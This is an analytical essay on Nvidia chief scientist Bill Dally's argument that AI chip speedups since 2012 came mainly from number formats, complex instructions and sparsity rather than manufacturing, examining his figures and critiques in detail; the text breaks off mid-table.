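# Bill Dally's argument that AI hardware gains come mostly from architecture, not Moore's law

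## What Dally claims and how the claim developed from 2009 to 2026

Bill Dally is the chief scientist of Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the chips used to train and run AI models. He argues that these chips became faster mostly because engineers organised them better, and only in small part because factories learned to make smaller transistors. He presented the latest version of this argument in a lecture at the National University of Singapore (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). He called Moore's law "largely dead" and said that a single Nvidia chip had become 5,000 times faster in 12 years, with better manufacturing contributing a factor of three.

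Dally came to this view from parallel computing, in which many processors work on one problem. He built experimental parallel machines at MIT from 1986 to 1997, then chaired the computer science department at Stanford, and joined Nvidia in January 2009, according to the announcement of the 20 May lecture (NUS, 2026). The video of the lecture came out in June.

### The terms of the argument

A chip carries billions of transistors, tiny switches that do arithmetic and hold data. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, traces it to an article Gordon Moore wrote for the trade journal *Electronics* in April 1965. Moore first predicted a doubling every year, and later versions changed the interval to 18 months or two years. People also use the name loosely for the growth in speed that once came with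 the extra transistors, and much of the disagreement over Dally's statements comes from that looser use.

Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues set out in 1974, tied speed to transistor counts. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly its capacitance (how much charge it must move) times the square of the voltage. When every length shrank by a factor of k, the capacitance fell by k. As long as engineers could lower the voltage by k as well, the energy per switch fell by k³. The same area then held k² times as many transistors, and each could switch k times as often. Total power stayed the same, so a denser chip ran faster without running hotter. This ended in the mid-2000s (The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* puts it at around 2006), when lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through transistors that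 were supposed to be off.

A process is the technology used to manufacture a chip. The industry names each process by a length, such as 28 nm or 4 nm, though the number no longer measures any one feature. Architecture is the way designers arrange the transistors into arithmetic units, instructions, memories and connections. A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, is designed to run one sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has many small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Nvidia made its first GPU, the GeForce 256, for real-time graphics. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* describes how later models became programmable and scientists began to express their own calculations as graphics so they could run them on GPUs.

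The 5,000 figure is a ratio of peak performance, which is the number of operations per second a chip could do if all its arithmetic units were always busy.

### 2009 and 2010: the end of power scaling

In Dally's first account of the problem, Moore's law still held. In *The Future of GPU Computing*, a set of slides from November 2009, Dally (2009) credited Moore with predicting transistor counts and falling power, but noted "No prediction of processor performance". Architecture had to turn the transistors into speed, and for the CPU it was no longer doing so at the old rate. Performance on a single sequence of instructions had grown by 25% a year, then by 52%, but growth had since slowed to 20%.

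His explanation was power. He estimated that a chip 20 mm on a side had room for 4,000 units that do 64-bit arithmetic, each using 50 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, 1.5 billion times a second. The arithmetic alone would draw 300 watts, as much as he allowed in the same talk for a whole GPU in 2017, including its memory and power supply. Sending a number across the chip took as much energy as ten operations, and sending one off the chip took as much as twenty. He proposed using many simple cores that work in parallel on data kept close by.

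Dally took the argument to a general audience in *Forbes* a few months later, on 29 April 2010 according to eWeek's *Nvidia Exec*. insideHPC's *Bill Dally on Moore's Law* reprints its main steps. Dally argued that Moore's prediction about transistors had led to a second prediction, that CPU performance would double every 18 months, which held only while the energy per operation kept falling. It had stopped falling, so "the CPU scaling predicted by Moore's Law is now dead". Putting two to twelve ordinary CPUs on one chip would not help, because each used too much energy per instruction; Dally compared it to building an aeroplane by putting wings on a train. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* relays a simpler comparison, in which a CPU is one person reading an essay word by word and a parallel chip is a group that takes a paragraph each.

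In the column, Dally expected the number of transistors, and cores, on a chip to quadruple every three years, according to a passage quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA VP Declares CPU Scaling, Moore's Law, Dead*. He wrote that running each core a little slower would let the chip more than triple its performance at the same power. His plan therefore depended on continued growth in transistor counts, which is Moore's law in the strict sense.

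Joel Hruska objected in HotHardware that Moore's law concerns the number of transistors that a maker can put on a chip at minimal cost, and that pronouncing it dead because CPUs had stopped doubling in speed was "little more than a straw man". Hruska was right about the definition, and Dally's own slide from five months earlier made the same distinction. Transistor density also kept rising. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* reports that density at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, rose from 16.6 million per square millimetre at 28 nm in 2011 to 138.2 million at 5 nm in 2020. That is a doubling about every three years, which is slower than Moore's pace. Hruska's correction does not undermine Dally's argument about power, which depends only on the end of Dennard scaling, and Hruska did not dispute that.

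Hruska's more fundamental objection was that many programs do not divide into parallel parts, and that GPUs excel "precisely in those rare cases" that do. Neural networks turned out to be a very large case, since they consist mainly of matrix multiplications whose parts can run in parallel. In 2012 two Nvidia GPUs trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, in about two weeks.

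### 2019 and 2020: specialized hardware

Over the following decade Dally came to expect less from process technology. In a lecture abstract published by the University of British Columbia's electrical and computer engineering department, he described all computing as limited by power. Process technology by then offered "little increase in efficiency", so the rest had to come from architecture and circuit design. In the abstract of *The Challenge of Future High-Performance Computing*, he wrote that the next generation of supercomputers would have to cut the energy per operation a hundredfold. He expected a factor of 4 from semiconductor technology, which left a factor of 25 to come from elsewhere. Both abstracts are undated, but the second describes future machines a thousand times as powerful as those then running. Dally was later widely quoted for dividing the credit in the same way.

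The outcome of Dally's own 2009 forecast also supports his argument. He had used Moore's law to project that a GPU would do 40 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2017. According to Dally (2019), in *The Future of Computing*, Nvidia's V100, released that year, did 15.7 trillion with its general-purpose parallel hardware, well under half of what he had projected. Its tensor cores, new units that only multiply small matrices, did 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit inputs, about three times his projection.

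Those 2019 slides come from his keynote at MICRO, an annual conference on processor architecture. Their wording, "Process Technology isn't Helping us Anymore" followed by "Moore's Law is Dead", is blunter than anything from 2010. In 2010 Dally used the second phrase to refer to the speed of CPUs, while transistor counts were still growing on schedule and parallel chips could use the extra transistors. By 2019 he meant that new processes no longer brought much performance, or much performance per watt, to any chip.

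*Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) argues for specialization as the next source of gains. An accelerator, as the paper uses the term, is hardware built for one class of applications, such as graphics, deep learning or genome analysis. A general-purpose processor spends 10 to 4,000 times as much energy fetching and interpreting an instruction as it does on a simple operation like addition. This overhead was tolerable while Moore's law kept making everything faster, but with Moore's law "largely ended", it became the obvious place to look for savings. The three researchers' own genomics accelerator, Darwin, ran up to 15,000 times faster than a CPU.

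Parallelism remained part of the theory. In the MICRO slides, specialization leads to efficiency, efficiency to parallelization, and parallelization to speed. A unit that uses less energy per operation leaves room for many more units under the same power limit. Dally was already interested in special hardware and could list accelerators of his own going back to 1985, but his view of where the next gains would come from had changed. In *Domain-Specific Accelerators*, an abstract from this period, he expected further scaling to "come primarily from specialization".

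Dally and colleagues argued that adding specialized instructions to a programmable processor gives much of the advantage of a separate accelerator at a fraction of the development cost. Nvidia's GPUs with tensor cores are processors of this kind. Dally therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion, as he did in 2010 when he recommended parallel chips to *Forbes* readers, but that does not make the energy figures wrong.

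### Huang's law and the thousandfold gain

At Nvidia's developer conference in 2018, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25 times in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law, and spoke of "a new law going on". Tekla Perry named this growth in GPU performance after Huang in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018), an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the electrical engineers' professional body. Perry's summary of the article reports Huang's view that it was time to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as circuits.

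Christopher Mims popularized the name "Huang's law" in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 and changed its meaning. As The Chip Letter recounts, Mims applied it to AI calculations and took his evidence from Dally, who had reported a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020, or more than a doubling every year. Mims worded the law as more than a doubling every two years, but Dally adopted the stricter yearly rate. Dally used the name in a 2020 keynote for Nvidia's Chinese conference and called a yearly doubling of AI performance "the metric that matters", as Merritt reported in *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*.

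Hruska, by then at *ExtremeTech*, objected again, arguing that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law, that a record of eight years was too short, and that chipmakers had been taking the easy gains. Only the first argument bears on Dally's claim, because it raises the question of how much of the gain would remain without better processes. Dally had not yet published an answer. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk from March of that year, still showed a 317-fold gain in eight years and named number formats, complex instructions and process as sources without saying how much each had contributed. By the autumn, he was claiming a thousandfold improvement in ten years, "a lot of it" from the way chips represent numbers, as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning's New Math* (2022).

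The full division came on 29 August 2023 at Hot Chips, a yearly meeting of chip designers. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, showed peak performance rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100, and split the gain into four factors that multiply to 1,000:

- number formats, about 16 times
- complex instructions, about 12.5 times
- process, about 2.5 times, for the whole way from 28 nm to 5 nm
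- sparsity, the skipping of zeros in a model, about 2 times

Dally told the engineers, "By and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation," according to the report that StatNano (2023) reprinted. That report listed the factor of 2.5 under the heading "Moore's Law". *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own account, went further and defined Moore's law as an observation that performance should double every two years. Hruska had attacked that reading in 2010, and Dally had ruled it out in his first slides.

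### From 1,000 to 5,000

Fifteen months later, Dally (2024) added Nvidia's B200 to the chart in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk at a National Academies workshop on the electricity use of data centres. The chip's 20,000 trillion operations per second raised the total gain fivefold. He now attributed a factor of 32 to number formats and 3 to process. He also added a factor of 2 for die size, because the B200 joins two of the largest dies (single pieces of silicon) that a factory can print to act as one GPU. He told the workshop that efficiency had improved 1,250 times, a quarter of the total performance gain, because the power that one GPU draws had increased fourfold.

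The Singapore lecture repeated the 2024 calculation. It covers the 12 years from the Kepler generation of 2012 to the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, so it counts no progress made after 2024. Dally acknowledged that the double die was the weakest part of the figure, saying "we kind of cheated a little bit", and in answer to a question he put the gain at "really 2,500". He compared the gain with growth in demand, saying that the computation needed to train a leading model had risen 10 million-fold since AlexNet. Running thousands of GPUs together had supplied the factor of about 2,000 that a single GPU did not cover. NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) focused on his view that new manufacturing processes bring diminishing returns.

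Energy has remained the limit in every version of the argument. Dally counted picojoules in 2009, and in 2026 he still used performance per watt to decide how much credit a process deserved. His preferred way around the limit moved from parallel cores to specialized hardware, and then to shorter numbers. The operations he counted changed as well. In the 2009 slides his energy figures were for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, and his forecast for 2017 gave separate totals for 32-bit and 64-bit operations. The 5,000 figure compares 32-bit operations on Kepler with 4-bit operations on Blackwell, with each counted as one operation.

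## How number formats, complex instructions and sparsity make a chip faster

Dally's factors multiply because a chip that uses shorter numbers and also does more work per instruction gains from both. The table compares Dally's 2023 and 2024 breakdowns.

| Factor | 2012 to 2023 (K20X to H100) | 2012 to 2024 (K20X to B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
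| Process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one GPU | none | 2 |
| Product of the factors | 1,000 | 4,800 |
| Peak performance, trillion operations per second | 3.94 to 4,000 | 3.94 to 20,000 |

Both products of the factors are close to the ratios of peak performance, 1,015 for the H100 and 5,076 for the B200. This is weak evidence for the individual factors, because only the total comes from the chips' specifications. Dally divided that total among the causes partly by estimating energy, so a larger share for one would mean a smaller share for another.

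### Shorter numbers

Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, so people who trained neural networks on it used FP32. This floating-point format works like scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which holds the digits. Researchers found that networks often gave equally accurate answers with far fewer digits, as StatNano recounts.

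Shorter numbers save the most energy in multiplication. A multiplier circuit, like long multiplication on paper, combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and then adds up the results. Two 8-bit numbers need 64 of these combinations and two 4-bit numbers need 16, so the work grows with the square of the length. The energy needed to add two numbers, or to move one along a wire, grows only in proportion to the length.

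Dally takes his energy figures from a table that Mark Horowitz of Stanford published in 2014. They are in picojoules and are for an old 45 nm process.

| Operation | 8-bit integer | 32-bit integer | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Add | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Integer multiplication follows the square rule closely: numbers four times as long take 15.5 times the energy, against a predicted 16. Floating point follows it less closely, since going from 32 bits to 16 divides the energy of a multiplication by 3.4 rather than 4. Neural networks follow nearly every multiplication with an addition, and the two operations together take 4.6 picojoules at 32 bits and 1.5 at 16, about a threefold saving. The saving in area is larger, since a 16-bit multiplier takes up less than a quarter of the area of a 32-bit one.

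In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally credited the move from 32 bits to 16 with a factor of 4, the move to 8 bits with another 4, and the move to 4 bits with "almost 4x". These factors multiply to nearly 64, but he gave the total as 32, which includes only a factor of 2 for the step from FP8 to FP4.

Halving the number of bits only doubles the speed of the B200 and H100. The B200 does 10,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 20,000 trillion in FP4, while the H100 goes from 1,000 trillion at 16 bits to 2,000 trillion at 8, without sparsity. Part of the reason is probably that shorter inputs do not shrink everything around the multiplier. Tensor cores still add up the products in a longer format, and the energy for moving data falls only in proportion to the number of bits. In an experimental accelerator that Nvidia's researchers built, arithmetic used a little under half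 of the energy. Nvidia can also choose to give one format more hardware. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia technical report, lists FP4 at twice the speed of FP8 on the GB200 and three times on the later GB300.

Dally's factor of 32 therefore seems to count energy savings for the first two halvings and the gain in speed for the last. Counting speed for all three would give number formats a factor of 8 and leave a factor of 4 to credit to some other cause. His choice is defensible when power is the limit, because the energy saved on each multiplication can run more multipliers. But how to divide the credit is a judgement that a chip's specifications cannot settle.

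### Fitting a model into four bits

An FP4 number can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The values are closer together near zero, where most of a network's weights are, and further apart towards the ends. The weights may all be much smaller than 0.5, so the format needs a scale factor to spread them across its range.

Engineers traditionally used one scale factor for a whole layer of a network. *VS-Quant* (2021), a paper from Dally's group at Nvidia, proposed a separate factor for each short run of numbers, which Dally calls vector scaling. NVFP4 applies the idea to blocks of 16 numbers. Each block has an 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number and brings the total to 4.5 bits. A further 32-bit factor covers the whole array and adds almost no bits per number.

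Suppose the largest of a block's 16 numbers is 0.30, and three of the others are 0.11, −0.07 and 0.02. The scale factor is 0.30 divided by 6, or 0.05. Dividing the four numbers by it gives 6, 2.2, −1.4 and 0.4, and the nearest FP4 values are 6, 2, −1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying these by 0.05 gives 0.30, 0.10, −0.075 and 0.025. (The example ignores the rounding of the scale factor itself.) If the whole layer shared one factor instead, and the layer's largest weight were 3.0, the factor would be 0.5 and the same four numbers would become 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.

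Dally also credits clipping. A few very large numbers force the representable values apart, so it can pay to set a limit and record everything beyond it as equal to the limit. Sakr, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training*, a paper that Dally co-wrote, gave a fast method for finding the limit with the smallest mean squared error. For integers of B bits and a limit s, Dally's slides give that error as

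error = p · s² · 4^(−B) / 3 + C

where p is the share of numbers within the limit and C is the mean squared error from clipping the rest. Take a 4-bit format and a layer in which one weight in a thousand is 0.8 and all the others lie within 0.2 of zero. With the limit at 0.8 the error is about 0.00083, all of it from rounding. With the limit at 0.2, rounding contributes 0.00005 and clipping 0.00036, so the total is halved.

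Dally estimates that clipping adds almost two bits of precision and vector scaling about one more. He said that clipping "winds up basically making NVFP4 work", but Nvidia's published training recipe does not depend on it. In that recipe, the largest number in each block sets the scale, as in the first example above, and nothing is clipped on purpose. Instead, for part of the calculation, the recipe mixes the numbers with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier over its neighbours. Clipping may matter more when engineers convert a finished model to four bits.

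### Complex instructions

On a GPU, each instruction has an overhead of about 30 picojoules for fetching and decoding it and fetching the numbers it needs, regardless of what the instruction does. Dally's 2019 slides list how many arithmetic operations each of four instructions performs and how much energy that arithmetic uses. The last column below shows the energy per operation, including the overhead.

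| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Energy per operation with overhead (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA: one 16-bit multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 15.75 |
| HDP4A: four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| HMMA: 16-bit matrix multiplication | 128 | 130 | 1.25 |
| IMMA: 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 1,024 | 230 | 0.25 |

HMMA, the instruction Nvidia introduced with its first tensor cores, multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds a third. Each of the 16 results takes four multiplications and four additions, for a total of 128 operations. Doing the same work with HFMA would take 64 instructions and use 1,920 picojoules on overhead, compared with 30 for a single HMMA instruction.

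Energy per operation falls from 15.75 picojoules to 1.25, a factor of 12.6. This is very close to the 12.5 in Dally's product, but it is calculated from his table, and he does not state this derivation himself. His later slides give 110 picojoules instead of 130 for the arithmetic in HMMA, which would raise the factor to 14.4. All the energies are for the same 45 nm process, so better manufacturing does not contribute to the ratio. The further drop to 0.25 picojoules for IMMA comes partly from its shorter numbers, which Dally counts separately.

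The gains from complex instructions are nearly used up. Dally estimates that on the GPUs Nvidia now ships, instruction overhead is about 11% of the energy spent on arithmetic, so removing it would save only about a tenth of the two combined. The gain he attributes to complex instructions was the same in 2023 and 2024.

The instructions also help only programs that consist largely of matrix multiplications. Dally considers this a small sacrifice, because almost every neural network relies on matrix multiplication. He is more wary of building a particular model design into a chip. In the lecture, he cited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with a new form of attention (the step in which a model relates the words of a text to one another). Hardware built for the older form would not have suited it.

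### Structured sparsity

In 2015 Dally and Song Han showed that they could remove most of the connections in a trained network without losing accuracy. Each removed connection becomes a multiplication by zero, which a chip could skip. But the zeros fell in irregular places, and the circuits that tracked them used up much of the saving. Dally said he spent the next four or five years looking for a practical method and published several ideas that turned out to be bad.

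Nvidia's solution, which arrived with the A100 in 2020, was to force the zeros into a regular pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. It works as follows:

1. Engineers train the model in the usual way.
2. In every group of four weights, they set the two nearest to zero to exactly zero. The group 0.9, −0.1, 0.05, 0.4 becomes 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4.
3. They train the model further with those zeros in place, so that the remaining weights can make up for the loss.
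4. The software stores only 0.9 and 0.4, with a 2-bit label for the position of each.
5. The tensor core uses the labels to pick out the two matching inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four.

Every group now needs the same amount of work, so the hardware can run at up to twice the normal rate. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse, usually the weights. The labels also take up space, so storage falls by less than half. A group of four 8-bit weights shrinks from 32 bits to 20.

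### Accuracy and speed in FP4

These are all peak figures. They matter only if a model still works after the change and the rest of the system can keep the arithmetic units busy.

The evidence on FP4's accuracy is mostly favorable. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, at 56.67% against 59.52%, but Nvidia suspected the gap was noise.

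However, Nvidia kept 16% of the model's linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32. It also kept attention in higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 broke down after 300 billion tokens. When they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16, their best recipe finished with a loss (the model's prediction error) less than 1.2% above that of a model trained in BF16. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was under 0.81%. They wrote that there was "still no definitive solution" and warned that weaker recipes often looked better than the strongest one early in training.

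Larger models have since been trained successfully. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters, trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much NVFP4 affected the loss, Nvidia switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points in training and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The gap in loss averaged less than 0.4%. Because this test stood in for a second full run in BF16, it could miss damage that 74 billion tokens cannot repair. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching to an 8-bit format late in training improved the loss but brought no lasting gain on any of the tests.

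Finished models also lose fairly little accuracy when converted to four bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of one model on 13 benchmark measures. The NVFP4 version was worse on seven, better on four and equal on two. Its largest loss was 2.4 percentage points, on a test of command-line tasks. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 stayed within about 1% of its FP8 accuracy on most tests.

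Nvidia, which sells the hardware, produced most of this evidence. But other companies also use low-precision numbers in their own models. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models were both trained to work with 4-bit weights in the parts that hold most of their parameters.

The gain in speed varies much more. FP4 runs at four times the peak rate of BF16 on a GB200, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports that training in NVFP4 was only about 20% faster overall than in BF16. If the 4-bit multiplications had run at four times the speed, they would have replaced only a little over a fifth of the original running time. The rest of the time goes to work that stays in higher precision and to converting numbers into NVFP4 before each multiplication, which Huang and colleagues say slows small layers the most. For the much larger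 Llama 3.1 405B, they report that training was 1.9 times as fast as in FP8, though they specify identical hardware only for their inference comparison.

Software accounts for part of the gap between peak and usable speed. Dally said Nvidia's engineers made the H100 two and a half to three times faster on a standard benchmark in six months without changing the hardware.

In inference, the speedup depends on the stage. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time. With a single user, it must read every weight from memory for each token and uses it in only one multiplication, so memory speed is the limit and tensor cores add little. Shorter numbers still help, but only in proportion to how much they reduce the data read. Replacing FP32 weights with NVFP4 would cut that data about sevenfold, well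 short of Dally's factor of 32. Serving many users together lets the chip use each weight more than once per read, so arithmetic speed matters again.

### Sparsity in practice

Structured sparsity is the hardest factor in the product to justify. vLLM's LLM Compressor, a widely used open-source tool for shrinking language models, no longer supports 2:4 sparsity "due to lack of hardware support and user interest" (*What is LLM Compressor?*). In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) compared the technique with using shorter numbers on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Whenever the chip offered a shorter format, moving to it was both faster and more accurate than adding sparsity.

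Once a model was in the shortest format the chip supported, sparsity made its linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, less than the promised factor of 2. Without retraining, pruning also greatly reduced accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B in FP8 solved 55% of a set of school mathematics problems, but only 3% after being pruned in one step. A pruned version that other developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens fully recovered its accuracy, and on an H100 it processed prompts 27% faster than the ordinary FP8 model. Chi, Zou and Wei report in *SlideSparse* that 2:4 pruning similarly cut Qwen3's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%.

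The B200's figure of 20,000 trillion operations depends on the hardest case, sparsity on top of FP4. Blackwell chips require zeros in adjacent pairs for this combination, which throws away more of the model. Qin retrained Llama for it on 1 billion tokens, but the model still solved only 13% of the problems, against 46% for the NVFP4 version without sparsity. More retraining might close the gap, since 1 billion tokens was not enough for ordinary 2:4 sparsity either. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) report a more hopeful result in *SpenseGPT*. They combined sparse and dense multiplications and made two models of more than 30 billion parameters generate text faster on B200s without losing accuracy. They used FP8, and believed theirs was the first such result for one-step pruning on recent GPUs.

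For most users today, the realistic peak is the one without sparsity, which is 2,000 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 10,000 trillion for the B200. Using that B200 figure lowers the 12-year gain from about 5,000-fold to about 2,500-fold, or about 1,250-fold for each of the chip's two dies.

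## How much of the gain belongs to the manufacturing process

Dally credits the manufacturing process with a threefold gain in performance per watt. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said that the names 28 nm and 4 nm suggest a gain of about seven times, but that "these numbers are a little bit made up". He trusts the metal pitch, the spacing between neighbouring wires on the chip, which shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

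But pitch is a length, so shrinking it threefold in both directions fits nine times as many transistors in the same area. The change in pitch is therefore consistent with a density gain of nearly 9. Whether Dally should multiply by 3 or 9 depends on whether power or area limits the chip's speed.

### An H100 at 28 nm

The table compares the K20X and the H100, the first and last GPUs in Dally's 2023 breakdown, to show how much transistor density rose. The K20X's figures come from TechPowerUp's *Tesla K20X*. The H100's transistor count and area come from NVIDIA (2022), and its power comes from TechPowerUp.

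| | K20X | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, billion | 7.08 | 80 | 11.3 |
| Area, mm² | 561 | 814 | 1.45 |
| Transistors per mm², million | 12.6 | 98.3 | 7.8 |
| Maximum power, watts | 235 | 700 | 3.0 |
| Peak performance, trillion operations per second | 3.94 | 4,000 | 1,015 |

At the K20X's density, a chip the size of the H100 would hold about 10.3 billion transistors, roughly an eighth of the H100's actual count. NVIDIA (2017) gives a slightly smaller area for the K40, a close relative of the K20X, which would raise the estimate to 10.5 billion. The H100's arithmetic units sit in eight large clusters, and a 28 nm chip of the same size would have room for about one of them.

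The B200 has 208 billion transistors on two dies. A magazine article on Readly (2024) puts the largest possible die at around 858 mm², so the B200 has at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre. That is more than nine times the K20X's density but only about a quarter above the H100's. According to the article, Nvidia joined two dies because the new process could not fit substantially more transistors into one.

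If Nvidia had built the H100's design at 28 nm, with the same area and clock speed, the chip would have an eighth of the circuits and do an eighth of the work. By Dally's estimate, each operation would take 2.5 times the energy, so the chip would draw about 225 watts, far below the H100's 700. Area would limit its performance long before power did. Eight of these chips could match one H100, but together they would draw around 1,750 watts.

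The better process therefore gives a factor of 2.5 to a data centre that can buy as many chips as it likes but has a fixed supply of electricity, and a factor of nearly 8 to a designer who has to fit everything on one die. Dally's choice of 2.5 makes sense for the data centre, but his headline figure is the peak performance of a single GPU, which the larger factor fits better.

Even 8 may be too low, because better processes also allow faster clocks. The K20X ran at 732 MHz, while the H100's peak figures imply about 1,780 MHz, or 2.4 times as fast. Crediting the process with that whole increase would raise its factor to about 19. This is best read as an upper limit, because designers can also raise the clock without a new process. NVIDIA's 2017 table lists the 28 nm K40 at no more than 875 MHz and the M40, also 28 nm, at 1,114 MHz.

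The factors multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Process supplied 1.3 of them on Dally's count, 3 if area is the limit, and a little over 4 at the upper bound. Design supplied more than half on every count, but its lead is much narrower than "3 out of 5,000" makes it sound.

These numbers are also a partial answer to Hruska's 2020 objection that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law. The Chip Letter concluded that Huang's law does depend on Moore's law, "but only in part". Dividing the H100's gain by 7.8 leaves a factor of 130 over 11 years, or a doubling every 19 months. Dividing by 19 leaves a doubling every 23 months, about the pace of Moore's law itself. Hruska was right that the yearly doubling needed better processes, but rapid growth might have continued without them. The calculation's weak point is its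 assumption that engineers could have used the same designs with an eighth of the transistors.

### Why the factors are not independent

Tensor cores make that assumption doubtful. The H100's 16-bit speed implies about 280,000 multiply-add pairs per clock cycle, compared with 2,688 for the K20X. Dally's 2019 slides give the area of these circuits at 45 nm as 1,640 square micrometres for a 16-bit multiplier, 1,360 for a 16-bit adder and 4,184 for a 32-bit adder. If area shrinks with the square of the nanometre figure in the process name, 280,000 pairs would cover between 325 and 630 mm² at 28 nm, or 40% to 77% of a chip the size of the H100. At the H100's actual density, they would cover only 5% to 10%.

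This estimate is rough because real tensor cores share circuits between multipliers. But the multipliers also need nearby memory to supply them with numbers. The H100 has 50 megabytes of level-2 cache, the memory that all its cores share, while the K40 had 1.5. A designer at 28 nm could have used complex instructions to save energy, but the chip would not have had room for enough multipliers and memory to turn that saving into the H100's speed. Dally multiplies the gains from instructions and process as separate factors, although part of the gain required both.

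Two Nvidia chips provide a fairly clean test of how much the manufacturing process contributes. The V100 has tensor cores, which its predecessor, the P100, lacked. Dally counts both as 16 nm chips. Nvidia calls the V100's process 12 nm, but density hardly changed, rising from 25 million transistors per square millimetre to 26 million. Both chips had a limit of 300 watts. Peak AI performance still rose almost sixfold, from 21.2 trillion operations per second to 125 trillion, with 38% more transistors on a die a third larger. Better manufacturing can explain very little of that increase.

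The step from the A100 to the H100 is more mixed. NVIDIA divided a roughly sixfold gain into 22% more processor blocks, twice the speed per block, another doubling from FP8, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. It said the new process made room for the extra blocks and allowed the faster clock, which together give a factor of 1.6. The H100 also had 48% more transistors than the A100 on a slightly smaller die. Some of them presumably helped double the speed of each block, which would make that gain only partly architectural.

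### The missing power

Dally's list of factors also has no entry for the fourfold rise in the power that one GPU draws. The second die accounts for about a doubling, which leaves another twofold rise in the power of each die.

The other four factors (number formats, complex instructions, process and sparsity) multiply to 2,400. Dally justifies them mostly by the energy they save, so their product should match the 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, but it is nearly twice as large. The mismatch is proportionally larger for the H100. Its factors multiply to 1,000, but its performance gain divided by its threefold rise in power is only about 340.

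At least one of the factors must therefore be too large as a measure of efficiency. The most likely one is number formats, because Dally credits fourfold savings to steps that only double a chip's speed, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this. If the factor for process is too large instead, better manufacturing would have improved efficiency even less than he says.

### The Accelerator Wall

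The most systematic challenge to the idea that specialization can replace better transistors came from Princeton. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, collected the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of what a chip should be able to do given its process, size, clock speed and power limit. They then compared pairs of chips on the same task:

specialization return = measured gain ÷ gain the model expects from the hardware

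Between 2012 and 2016, the performance per square millimetre of Bitcoin-mining chips rose by a factor of 510. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7.

In the model, which covers both limits discussed above, an 800 mm² chip with 5 nm transistors could in principle do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45 nm chip. An 800-watt limit reduces that to about 300 times, because the chip cannot run all its transistors at once. The H100 is close to this size and power, so Dally has good reason not to credit the manufacturing process with the full increase in transistor density.

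Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the method to four kinds of task. An ASIC is a chip designed for one job, and an FPGA is a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Task and type of chip | Gain in performance | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
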